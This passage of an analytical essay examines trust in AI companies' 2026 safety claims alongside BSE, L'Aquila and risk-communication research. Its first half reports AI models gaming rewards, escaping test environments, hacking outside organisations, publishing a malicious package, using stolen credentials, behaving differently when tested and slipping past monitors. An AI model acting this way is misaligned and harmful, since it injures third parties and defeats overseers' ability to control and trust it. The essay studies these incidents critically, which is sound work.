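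The 16 people asked probably knew better than any outsider what the model could do in their laboratory, and asking them was reasonable when the models were becoming too capable for the usual tests. But they had a stake in the answer, and they used the same tools and talked to the same colleagues, so their 16 replies were not independent measurements. By August, Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had become so easy that they could no longer distinguish one strong model from another, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's second report.

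That second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for the period to mid-July, set out the company's argument on misalignment as eight claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it: such misalignment is "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given experience with deliberately bad training, "somewhat unlikely" given how Anthropic trained these particular models, and "unlikely" given tests of the models.

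To see how four such phrases could add up to "very unlikely", suppose that each piece of evidence on its own would persuade someone who started with an open mind. Let "unlikely" mean a 20 percent chance, which is odds of 0.25 to 1, and "somewhat unlikely" a 35 percent chance, or odds of 0.54 to 1. (The percentages are invented for the illustration.) If the four pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply:

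0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018

That is a chance of about 2 percent, which most people would call very unlikely. But all four might depend on one assumption, such as that a model can't hide its faults from the people looking for them. They would then be closer to a single piece of evidence, and the chance would stay near 20 percent. Staff have to judge how much the evidence overlaps, and in this example their judgement changes the answer tenfold.

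Another of the eight claims is that the company's list of threats is sufficient. Tests of a model can't establish that, because people design the tests after they have thought of the threats. (Anthropic also printed a review of the assessment by Claude, whose behaviour it was assessing.)

Staff can be wrong about their own safeguards too. In February Anthropic counted real-time filters among its main protections against biological weapons. In August it disclosed that those filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, and it downgraded its February assessment. The contractors were unlikely to be terrorists, so the added danger may have been small. But Anthropic made the same mistake as Donald Acheson's advisers, who judged the safety of beef by a slaughterhouse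 precaution that nobody had properly checked.

The same report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Readers who first saw the rating in August could easily have found "low" comforting, although it was worse than the previous rating.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these facts, unlike the British officials who in 1990 cut the awkward passages from a paper on beef. The company made other embarrassing disclosures in August. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources, and a production training run in which the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour.

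### Low because the models were weak

METR reviewed the August report in two parts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither.

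METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had concluded. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A newspaper could truthfully have reported either the agreement or the criticism.

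A model may be low-risk because its capabilities are limited, so the risk should be reassessed as capabilities grow. The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Britain's CJD surveillance unit faced the same uncertainty in 1992 about whether its methods would detect a higher risk.

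In November METR published the second part, this time after seeing a great deal of internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought that the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up research, and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold by then. Five days later Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

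If the review is right that the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, and that the models are improving about twice as fast as before, the risk may not stay low for long.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's work either. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason to keep it secret, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR doesn't sell the model.

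### Why is alignment so hard to measure?

Alignment depends on what people intend, and they leave most of their intentions unspoken. A manager who tells an AI agent to book the cheapest flight to Rome also intends it not to hack the airline, though she would never think to say so to a human assistant. No tester can list everything a user doesn't want, so alignment tests cover a sample, which reflects what the testers have already imagined.

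Training has the same difficulty, because developers reward a proxy for good behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company was training in February 2026 with a reward meant to encourage honesty. The model learned to earn the reward by adding many disclaimers and caveats, so a test that counted caveats would have scored it as unusually honest. It also began to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. Staff noticed and discarded three days of training.

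In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Some were broken, and others let a model earn a reward by cheating. To see how the exploitable tasks affect a model, researchers trained a separate one on 80 of them. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on making biological weapons to score well with the program that graded it. Anthropic's ordinary models did not go that far in the same simulations. The experiment is good evidence that flawed training tasks can cause dangerous behaviour, but weaker evidence about the ordinary models, because researchers observed them only in simulations.

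Developers also publish scores on safety benchmarks, but a model can score well just because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues gave many models a set of ability tests, reduced the results to one general score, and checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed it. Many followed it closely, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A company could therefore build a larger model, do no extra work on safety, and announce a better safety score. On some benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge useful for weapons, more capable models did worse. The models in the study are out of date, but anyone can repeat the check on new ones. The findings add to the doubts about construct validity that Bean and colleagues raised in their review of 445 benchmarks.

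In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that it is hard to tell from alignment benchmarks whether a company's training has made a model better behaved or only taught it to do well on the tests. She also notes that companies seldom make structured, standard claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it, as a small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 suggested. In the August report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that models might recognize tests more often than the company believed. If they do, a good result could mean either that the model is aligned or only that it behaves well when somebody seems to be watching. Testers can make a test more realistic, but that may make it unsafe. For example, a model can easily recognize a simulated bank with no customers, but testing it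 in a real bank would be irresponsible.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that many researchers consider behaviour alone insufficient evidence for strong safety guarantees, so some study a model's internal workings instead. Others read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, also relies on limits to what the model could do in secret. It treats the abilities to reason in ways people can't read, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively as relevant. A model that lacked these abilities would have trouble hiding a plan. This argument is sensible and testers can check it, but it becomes weaker as models improve.

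### OpenAI's agents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face's systems. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes hundreds of agents hacking Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other OpenAI agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions, or attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code.

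The break-in fell outside what OpenAI promised in its 2025 framework. The framework defined severe harm as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the break-in came nowhere near either. It also required safeguards for highly capable models before release, and these models were still in testing. OpenAI had even anticipated the ability, since the framework counted a model as highly capable in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit useful software flaws by itself. But a customer who had heard only that OpenAI tested its models carefully before release might reasonably have assumed that the tests were safe for other companies.

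A smaller case occurred in Australia on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent got into a public portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that the portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and that the government said nobody's personal information had been accessed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach after a phone call with Sam Altman and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.

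OpenAI replied that "our models took actions we did not intend". Under the ordinary definition of alignment, that is an admission that the models were misaligned on this occasion. OpenAI's public Model Spec, which required models to stay within the scope people had agreed for them, describes how the company wants its models to behave, so a break-in can violate it without proving it false. A reader who took the document as a description of what the models would do misread it.

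OpenAI also reported that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, reading public information from the financial regulator and census data. It said it had found no evidence of a compromise. On the same day, the research group Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Both statements could be true, because "no evidence of a compromise" does not rule out failed attempts.

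OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models, and by the end of September it had delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns raised by its researchers. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the company had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment". No incident could prove this false, since nobody outside the company knows where the bar is. The delay is better evidence of a high bar than the statement is, because the company had to give something up.

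### Google and Meta

Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test of its cybersecurity skills. It guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Google's promise to keep risks at "manageable levels" is too vague to check against the event, because a manager at Google could call three small break-ins manageable and a manager at one of the hacked companies could disagree.

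Meta also disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a test and hacked another company, and blamed a misconfiguration. Meta's framework of February 2025 was more specific than Google's phrase. One of the outcomes Meta aimed to prevent was an AI system that could, by itself, take over a large company's network protected to the best current standards. Outsiders can't compare the incident with that threshold because the brief public account doesn't describe the victim's security. If that security was weak, the break-in is little evidence that the model could take over a network protected to the best standards.

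Irregular, an outside company that builds security tests, ran the tests at Google and Meta. It also ran the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems, so these were not three independent containment failures.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. It reported this on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. In each test, the model was supposed to retrieve secret information from a simulated network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

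In the case that later worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the address. It tried and failed to obtain money for the phone number, then found an email provider that didn't require one. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet was simulated.

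Anthropic's February statements are consistent with the incidents, but only narrowly. The company had written that it did not believe Claude Opus 4.6 had dangerous coherent goals, and it later found no sign that a model in any of the incidents was pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task. February's "very low" rating for sabotage covered models tampering with the organizations using them in ways that could lead to a catastrophe, whereas the models in these incidents attacked third parties. The incidents therefore fall outside the rating, but they weaken the evidence for it. Anthropic had relied on alignment audits, and it later admitted that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

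Anthropic's explanation of 30 July was much worse. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" and said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model had stopped when it realized the target was real.

Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported trouble in its own tests of Mythos 5. Its testers had deliberately switched on internet access, so a misconfigured connection could not explain what happened. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent. In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 runs had led to a break-in, about 1 in 23,500.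 The Institute's rate is nearly 5,000 times higher, partly because the Institute counted a wider range of actions, and probably also because most of Anthropic's runs never had an open connection. A company that quoted only the lower rate would describe its tests accurately but would reveal very little about what the model does when it can reach the internet.

By 31 August Anthropic was describing a security failure and two alignment problems, and acknowledged that "our models are not perfectly aligned". In September it withdrew its first account, writing that it should not have been so definite about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was what the models had said about them. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, changing the evidence it saw that the internet was real. Stronger evidence hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when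 the evidence was unambiguous. When they reran the newest model, whose restraint had been a reason for optimism, it kept attacking in most runs.

Anthropic's July statement is the most clearly refuted of all the companies' statements about these incidents. It was specific enough to test, and within six weeks Anthropic had run an experiment that counted against it and published the result. It would be unfair to hold this against Anthropic while excusing a company whose statements were too vague to be refuted.

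Anthropic's tests supported part of the original account, its July claim that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the attacks. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three main incidents, and a separate safeguard for coding agents would have stopped two. Yann LeCun and other critics who blame careless security also have a point, because Anthropic agrees that sealed test environments would have prevented the break-ins. But a sealed environment only prevents a model from acting on its willingness to attack strangers, and the companies sell these models for use outside sealed environments.

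In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. In every harmful run, the newer models had first said, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. The 30 percent figure may therefore overstate how often they would harm real people. It could also be too low if models have learned to be careful in scenes that resemble a famous incident. Anthropic was cautious about both the result and its meaning, and said that building alignment tests that represent how a model behaves in use is an open research problem.

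In August, while gathering records for METR, staff found a fourth incident that the first search had missed. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems in January, so when Anthropic rated that model's risk in its February report, it did not know about the most relevant thing a version of the model had done. The company then searched about 481 million records and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found all four known incidents and nothing else as serious. There is some reason to doubt that result, because a new Anthropic monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model's reasoning insisted that everything was simulated, and the monitor made the same mistake.

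## What happens to trust when a reassurance fails?

The psychologist Paul Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that people lose trust in those who manage risks much faster than they gain it. He asked people how different news about a nuclear power station would change their trust in its managers, and they said bad news would change it far more than good news. Researchers call this the asymmetry principle. One reason is that a leak happens on a particular day and newspapers report it, but a year without leaks gives them no event to report.

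### Fourteen successes for one failure

Even a perfectly fair listener would show this asymmetry. Suppose a woman is 90 percent sure her country's food agency is reliable. She thinks a reliable agency's reassurances fail 1 percent of the time and an unreliable agency's fail 20 percent of the time.

If 1,000 such agencies, 900 reliable and 100 unreliable, each issued one reassurance, 9 of the reliable agencies and 20 of the unreliable ones would be wrong. If her agency is among those 29 failures, the chance that it is reliable is 9 in 29, or about 31 percent. If it is among the 971 successes, the chance is 891 in 971, or about 92 percent. Her confidence in the agency, which starts at 90 percent, therefore falls about 59 points after one failure and rises about 2 points after one success.

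She started with odds of 9 to 1 that the agency was reliable. A failure divides those odds by 20, because failures are 20 times as common among unreliable agencies as among reliable ones. A success multiplies them by only 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. After one failure, the agency therefore needs about 14 successes in a row to bring her back to 90 percent confidence. If it issues one important reassurance a year, that takes about 14 years.

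Even so, trust in experts won't necessarily decline. She expects a failure at only 29 of the 1,000 agencies, and the small gains in confidence from the other 971 exactly offset the large losses from those 29. Her average confidence across all 1,000 is still 90 percent.

How much trust a listener loses depends on how often she expects a reliable source to be wrong. Suppose she is 90 percent confident that a weather forecaster is good, and she thinks that good forecasters miss 10 percent of the time and bad ones 20 percent. One missed forecast lowers her confidence only to 82 percent. A failure damages trust more when people believe that a reliable speaker almost never fails, and a speaker who says there is "no risk" encourages that belief.

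A reassurance should build trust only when events have tested it. vCJD develops so slowly that a year without cases was almost equally likely whether an agency was right or wrong about beef, so such a year should hardly have changed anyone's opinion. Ministers who repeated every year that beef was safe should not have earned a careful listener's trust by doing so.

### The same news, different listeners

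People start with different levels of trust, so they end up with very different levels after the same failure. With the food agency's failure rates, someone who was 99 percent sure of the agency would still be 83 percent sure after one failure. Someone who was 50 percent sure would drop to about 5 percent.

People also disagree about what counts as bad news. *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a survey of people in Britain about GM food. Overall, bad news affected trust more than good news did, as Slovic had found, but this was mainly true of people in the middle. People who were clearly for or against GM food mostly interpreted events in line with their existing beliefs. For example, if an agency recalled a batch of GM maize, a supporter could conclude that the inspectors were doing their job, and an opponent that the maize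 had been dangerous all along.

*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports a similar result from two surveys on nuclear power and the food supply, in which both the kind of news and people's initial trust mattered. In experiments by Mathew White and Richard Eiser, people reacted less strongly to bad news when it was vague and when they thought the hazard was small. The asymmetry between failures and successes is therefore real, but its size isn't the same for everybody.

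### When the unlikely happens

A volcanologist says that lava is "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres, and it does. If she meant a 20 percent chance, she made no mistake, since events with that probability should happen one time in five. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested how much credibility she would still lose, and whether different wording would have protected it.

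In the first experiment, 291 people recruited online read one of four versions of the forecast: "unlikely", "20% likelihood", or the two together in either order. They rated how knowledgeable the expert seemed and how much they trusted her to give complete and unbiased information. Then they learned that the lava had flowed further than 3.5 kilometres, and rated her again.

The forecaster lost credibility in every version, most with "unlikely" and least with the number alone. After allowing for the other factors in the analysis, the wording explained about 8 percent of the variation in how much credibility she lost, a modest effect. She still lost significantly more credibility when "20% likelihood" appeared in brackets after "unlikely" than when the number appeared alone. People judged the forecast more correct when the number came first than when they read only the word.

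Earlier experiments suggest why "unlikely" does so badly. Researchers showed people a chart of how far something such as floodwater might spread, and asked them to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". People tended to choose a distance beyond any in the chart, which means they were using "unlikely" for something with no recorded chance of happening. Some of Donald Acheson's listeners had similarly taken "safe" to mean that there was no risk at all.

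In a second experiment, Jenkins and colleagues gave 243 people a forecast about a flood or a forest fire. The expert again lost the most credibility by saying "unlikely", and the wording explained about 9 percent of the variation in credibility. A single figure of 20 percent and a range of 10 to 30 percent did equally well. A third experiment, with 246 people, found no clear difference between the single figure, that range and a narrower one. This conflicts with a 2010 study of terrorism forecasts by Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, in which people blamed a forecaster less after a surprise if he had given a range. On this evidence, a number protects credibility better than "unlikely" does, but it isn't clear that a range is better than a single figure.

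The wording affected what people thought of the expert but had little or no effect on what they said they would do. After the surprise, people in the first experiment leaned more towards evacuating, and those in the other two would pay more for insurance, whichever forecast they had read. They had learned that the hazard was real, and the wording made little difference to that. The decisions were imaginary, though, so no one faced the disruption or expense of a real evacuation.

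### Sixty percent, or between fifty and seventy

The volcanologist's forecast was sound, so the experiment about her measures how much trust a forecaster loses through bad luck. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) examines a government that claims more certainty than it has. In November 2020, before people had heard much about how well the new Covid-19 vaccines worked, the researchers asked 328 adults in the UK to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine on the news.

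Half of the participants read a confident announcement in which a representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60 percent effective, said there was "a very good chance" it would work for them, and promised that it would bring down infections and allow the government to lift restrictions. The others read that the vaccine was between 50 and 70 percent effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that the government "may" be able to lift restrictions. All the participants then imagined reading, a week later, that better research put the effectiveness nearer to 40 percent.

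Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated, although the researchers had expected the confident announcement to do better. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but further among people who had read the confident version. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations, which psychologists call a small to medium effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the cautious announcement would have higher trust about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

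Both announcements were wrong, because 40 percent lies outside the range of 50 to 70. The cautious representative still kept more trust, presumably because he had told people he might be wrong. Willingness to be vaccinated also fell more in the confident group, by the same 0.34 standard deviations, although the final gap between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. In an earlier study of investment forecasts, members of the same team found that investors distrusted a forecaster who had hidden his uncertainty but did not withdraw their money, which suggests that people can blame the speaker and still accept the product.

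Batteux and colleagues changed several things together, so they can't tell whether the range, the explanation or the more modest promises protected trust in the cautious representative. Their participants were 71 percent women and had an average age of 35. They also had very little trust in the government's handling of the pandemic to begin with, so they had less trust to lose than other people might. Participants saw one contradiction a minute after the announcement, whereas a real government would face months of news.

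### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Officials often assume that admitting uncertainty reduces trust. If they are right, a speaker who admits it will certainly lose some trust now, while one who offers a reassurance may lose more later if it fails.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people, on how disclosing uncertainty immediately affects trust. In the first, people read a figure about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

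The team pooled their four online experiments and found that giving a numerical range reduced trust in the source by 0.03 standard deviations, which is almost nothing, while stating the uncertainty in words reduced it by 0.21. Trust in the figure itself fell more, by 0.15 with a range and 0.55 with words. The drop in trust in the figure is partly reasonable, since readers should rely less on a figure when they learn it is uncertain.

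The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw an article that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9 percent, as an "estimated" 3.9 percent, or as an estimate with a range from 3.7 to 4.1 percent. The 1,531 who answered the questions trusted the statisticians about equally in all three cases. In an earlier experiment, however, the word "estimated" had not made people think the number was any less certain. A press officer who adds the word to a reassurance may feel she has been honest about the uncertainty, but few readers will notice that uncertainty.

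Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) ran an international follow-up with 10,519 participants, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*. They found that giving a numerical range around Covid-19 statistics slightly reduced trust in the number but did not change trust in the source.

People also seem to distinguish between uncertain advice and an adviser who lacks confidence. For *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, some of whom predicted the results of sports matches with an adviser's help. In examples from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), people thought less of advisers who began "I am not sure, but I think that the Chicago Cubs will win". But they rated an adviser who said the Cubs had a 57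 percent chance at least as highly as one who said they would win, and when they had to choose between advisers, most preferred uncertain advice. The exception was an otherwise confident adviser who said "probably". Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later found that people usually followed a numerical forecast at least as often when it came with a confidence interval.

Some evidence suggests that admitting uncertainty can also reduce trust. Batteux and colleagues cite a study of an imaginary new pandemic in which very uncertain verbal messages, such as "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be", reduced both trust and willingness to be vaccinated. A review of 48 experiments by Gustafson and Rice found that most of the harm came from showing experts disagreeing with one another, while error ranges and probabilities had neutral or positive effects. Oliver and Pearce (2023), in *Under what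 conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, draw on that review to argue that scientists worry too much about admitting uncertainty. This is reassuring for a scientist with a good error range, but it doesn't help a committee whose members disagree. The nine scientists who can't agree on a food preservative would have to choose between hiding their dispute and risking a loss of trust.

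An official who cares only about how much people trust her can roughly compare admitting doubt with overclaiming. Admitting doubt in words lowers trust in her by 0.21 standard deviations now, and overclaiming lowers it by an extra 0.34 if events contradict her. She does better by admitting doubt only if the chance of contradiction is above 0.21/0.34, or about 62 percent. If she gives a numerical range instead, the immediate loss is only 0.03, and the threshold drops to about 9 percent. These figures come from different studies on different subjects, so the thresholds are only illustrations. Batteux's participants did not penalize the cautious announcement at all beforehand, and in that case admitting doubt is better at any chance of contradiction.

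The calculation also shows why officials might keep overclaiming. The risk at L'Aquila was perhaps 2 percent, which is below even the lower threshold, so an official who cared only about his reputation would still have said "no danger". Officials therefore need a reason to be candid other than their reputation.

### False alarms cost trust too

An official could avoid ever giving a failed reassurance by warning people about everything. The United States has a long record of what happens when warnings are wrong, because its National Weather Service issues so many for tornadoes. The service can issue a false alarm or fail to warn of a tornado. For people who had relied on the absence of a warning, the second error is much like a failed reassurance.

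*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) used a large survey of people in tornado-prone regions to study false alarms and missed tornadoes. In 2013, Ripberger and colleagues had described a September 2012 survey of 4,006 such people. People who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter after the next warning. Their impressions of its accuracy came partly from the actual record of warnings and tornadoes where they lived. But a survey can't establish whether those impressions reduced trust, since people who already distrust the service may remember its mistakes better.

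The effect on trust matters because it can lead to deaths. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, a statistical study of tornadoes up to 2004, found that tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent.

Other researchers doubt that false alarms make people stop listening to warnings. In four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, people's beliefs about how often warnings were false did not match the record in their counties. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they would take shelter. People also define false alarms differently. If a tornado passes five miles away, one family will be grateful for the warning and another will complain about having sheltered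 for an hour.

The surveys weaken the explanation that people consciously count false alarms and then ignore the siren, but I would not reject the death figures because of what people say they would do.

<br>

### What happened to trust after BSE?

In 2000 a House of Lords committee wrote of a "crisis of trust" in British science and used BSE as one of its main examples. Polls from the 1990s show less change than that phrase suggests. Since 1983 the polling company MORI, now Ipsos, has asked people in Britain which professions they generally trust to tell the truth. In 1993, 84 percent trusted doctors and 11 percent trusted government ministers. In 1997, the year after the government announced that BSE had probably killed people, the figures were 86 and 12 percent.

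The chief medical officers who had called beef safe were doctors, yet trust in doctors did not fall. Trust in ministers was already so low that it could hardly fall. MORI first asked about scientists in 1997, when 63 percent of people trusted them, so its polls can't show whether BSE had already reduced trust in scientists. By 2018, 85 percent trusted them.

Trust could still have dropped in 1996 and recovered before the next poll. A question about doctors in general can also miss distrust of them on one subject. Some of the Scottish parents who remembered John Gummer's hamburger doubted what doctors told them about the MMR vaccine, but might well have told a pollster that they trusted doctors.

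*Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* tracks a narrower kind of trust using the Eurobarometer, a survey the European Commission runs in every member state. British trust in the people managing the risks of biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999, during a period of bad news about the technology. It then rose sharply by 2002, although the asymmetry principle predicts that lost trust recovers slowly.

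One possible explanation is that people were no longer judging the same institutions. Britain had elected a new government in 1997, and the Food Standards Agency opened in 2000. The listener in the food agency example needs 14 successes to forgive the old agency, but she may give a new one a fresh start. The survey was about biotechnology, not beef, so it can't show how quickly people forgave the officials responsible for BSE.

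### Whose trust suffers?

Average trust can rise while some people lose trust altogether. If 80 people in 100 each gain one point of trust and the other 20 each lose two, the average goes up by 0.4. Oliver and Pearce cite survey evidence that overall trust in science has increased in the UK since the Covid-19 pandemic began, but so has the division between those who trust it and those who don't.

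*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports on a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Almost 35 percent reported that the way scientists and politicians had communicated about Covid-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Their distrust had spread to vaccines that had nothing to do with the pandemic. But the survey covered only hesitant people, who may have been looking for a respectable reason for doubts they already had.

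The economists Cevat Giray Aksoy, Barry Eichengreen and Orkun Saka found signs of much longer-lasting damage. In *Revenge of the Experts* (2020), they combined a worldwide survey from 2018 with records of epidemics since 1970. People whose country had an epidemic when they were between 18 and 25 trusted scientists less, even many years later. Their opinion of science itself was no worse, and the loss of trust was concentrated among people with little scientific education. This suggests that young adults can remain distrustful for life even as the national average recovers. However, the study compares people who did and did not live through epidemics, and it doesn't separate the effects of a failed reassurance from those of the disease itself.

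The evidence from L'Aquila is mostly testimony. Bereaved relatives such as Vincenzo Vittorini very likely lost trust in the officials. But without a survey from before the earthquake, we can't say how far trust fell across the city, or whether residents blamed seismologists as much as civil protection officials.

### Error, overclaiming and concealment

Reassurances that fail can involve three kinds of conduct: honest forecasting, overclaiming and concealment. A forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance of a flood that then happens has made an honest forecast that turned out badly. Gummer overclaimed when he cited "clear scientific evidence" that beef was safe. The officials who agreed not to raise the subject of mechanically recovered meat were concealing it.

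Jenkins and colleagues found that even an honest forecaster lost credibility when her forecast failed, however she had phrased it. When Batteux and colleagues contradicted a confident announcement and a cautious one with the same new evidence, trust fell more after the confident one. None of these experiments tested what happens when people discover that a speaker knew the truth and hid it.

There is good reason to expect concealment to damage trust the most. Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, summarize decades of research as showing that we trust people who seem knowledgeable, similar to ourselves and honest. We trust doctors, for example, because we think they are competent, share our concerns and tell us what they think. An honest error gives us a reason to doubt a doctor's competence. If we find out she hid a bad test result, we will also doubt her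 honesty and her concern for us.

Concealment also makes the speaker's later reassurances worthless, including the true ones. Suppose a father thinks a new food has a 5 percent chance of being harmful. He believes an honest agency would call a harmless food safe 99 percent of the time and a harmful one safe 20 percent of the time. If he thinks the agency is honest and it calls this food safe, his estimate should fall to about 1 percent. If he learns that the agency calls every food safe, its statement gives him no information, and his estimate should stay at 5 percent even if the agency is right about this food.

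The survey of vaccine-hesitant people offers limited support. Of the 265 who had become more sceptical of vaccines in general, about 61 percent felt that key information was missing, including about uncertainties and harms, and about 91 percent blamed communication they could not understand. An agency that publishes everything in a form only specialists can read may therefore look to the public much like one that is hiding something.

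Britain's BSE inquiry heard evidence in public from 1998 and published its report in October 2000, and during those years newspapers reported what officials had left out. Trust in the managers of biotechnology still rose sharply between 1999 and 2002. The inquiry may have had nothing to do with the rise, but two years of embarrassing disclosures evidently did not prevent it. This gives little support to the usual fear of officials who conceal a risk, that people will panic or stop trusting them if they hear about it.

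## What does this predict for trust in AI safety claims?

AI companies have much less trust to lose than the doctors who vouched for British beef. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, published in June 2026, 59 percent distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly and 67 percent distrusted the government to regulate it (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026). The survey came out before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

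Low trust makes any further loss hard to see. In the food agency example, a listener who was 90 percent sure of the agency lost 59 points of confidence after one failure. A listener who starts only 10 percent sure drops to about half a percent, a loss of less than 10 points. The failure is equally strong evidence for both, but a pollster would hardly notice the second listener's loss.

AI also has no single official spokesperson. In 1990 a minister and the chief medical officer told the public that beef was safe, and in L'Aquila one official spoke for the country's scientists. Someone who asks today whether AI is safe can listen to rival companies, a government institute, Yann LeCun, or researchers who think he is badly wrong. If one source turns out to be wrong, people can switch to another without losing trust in experts altogether, but they can also choose whichever source already agrees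 with them.

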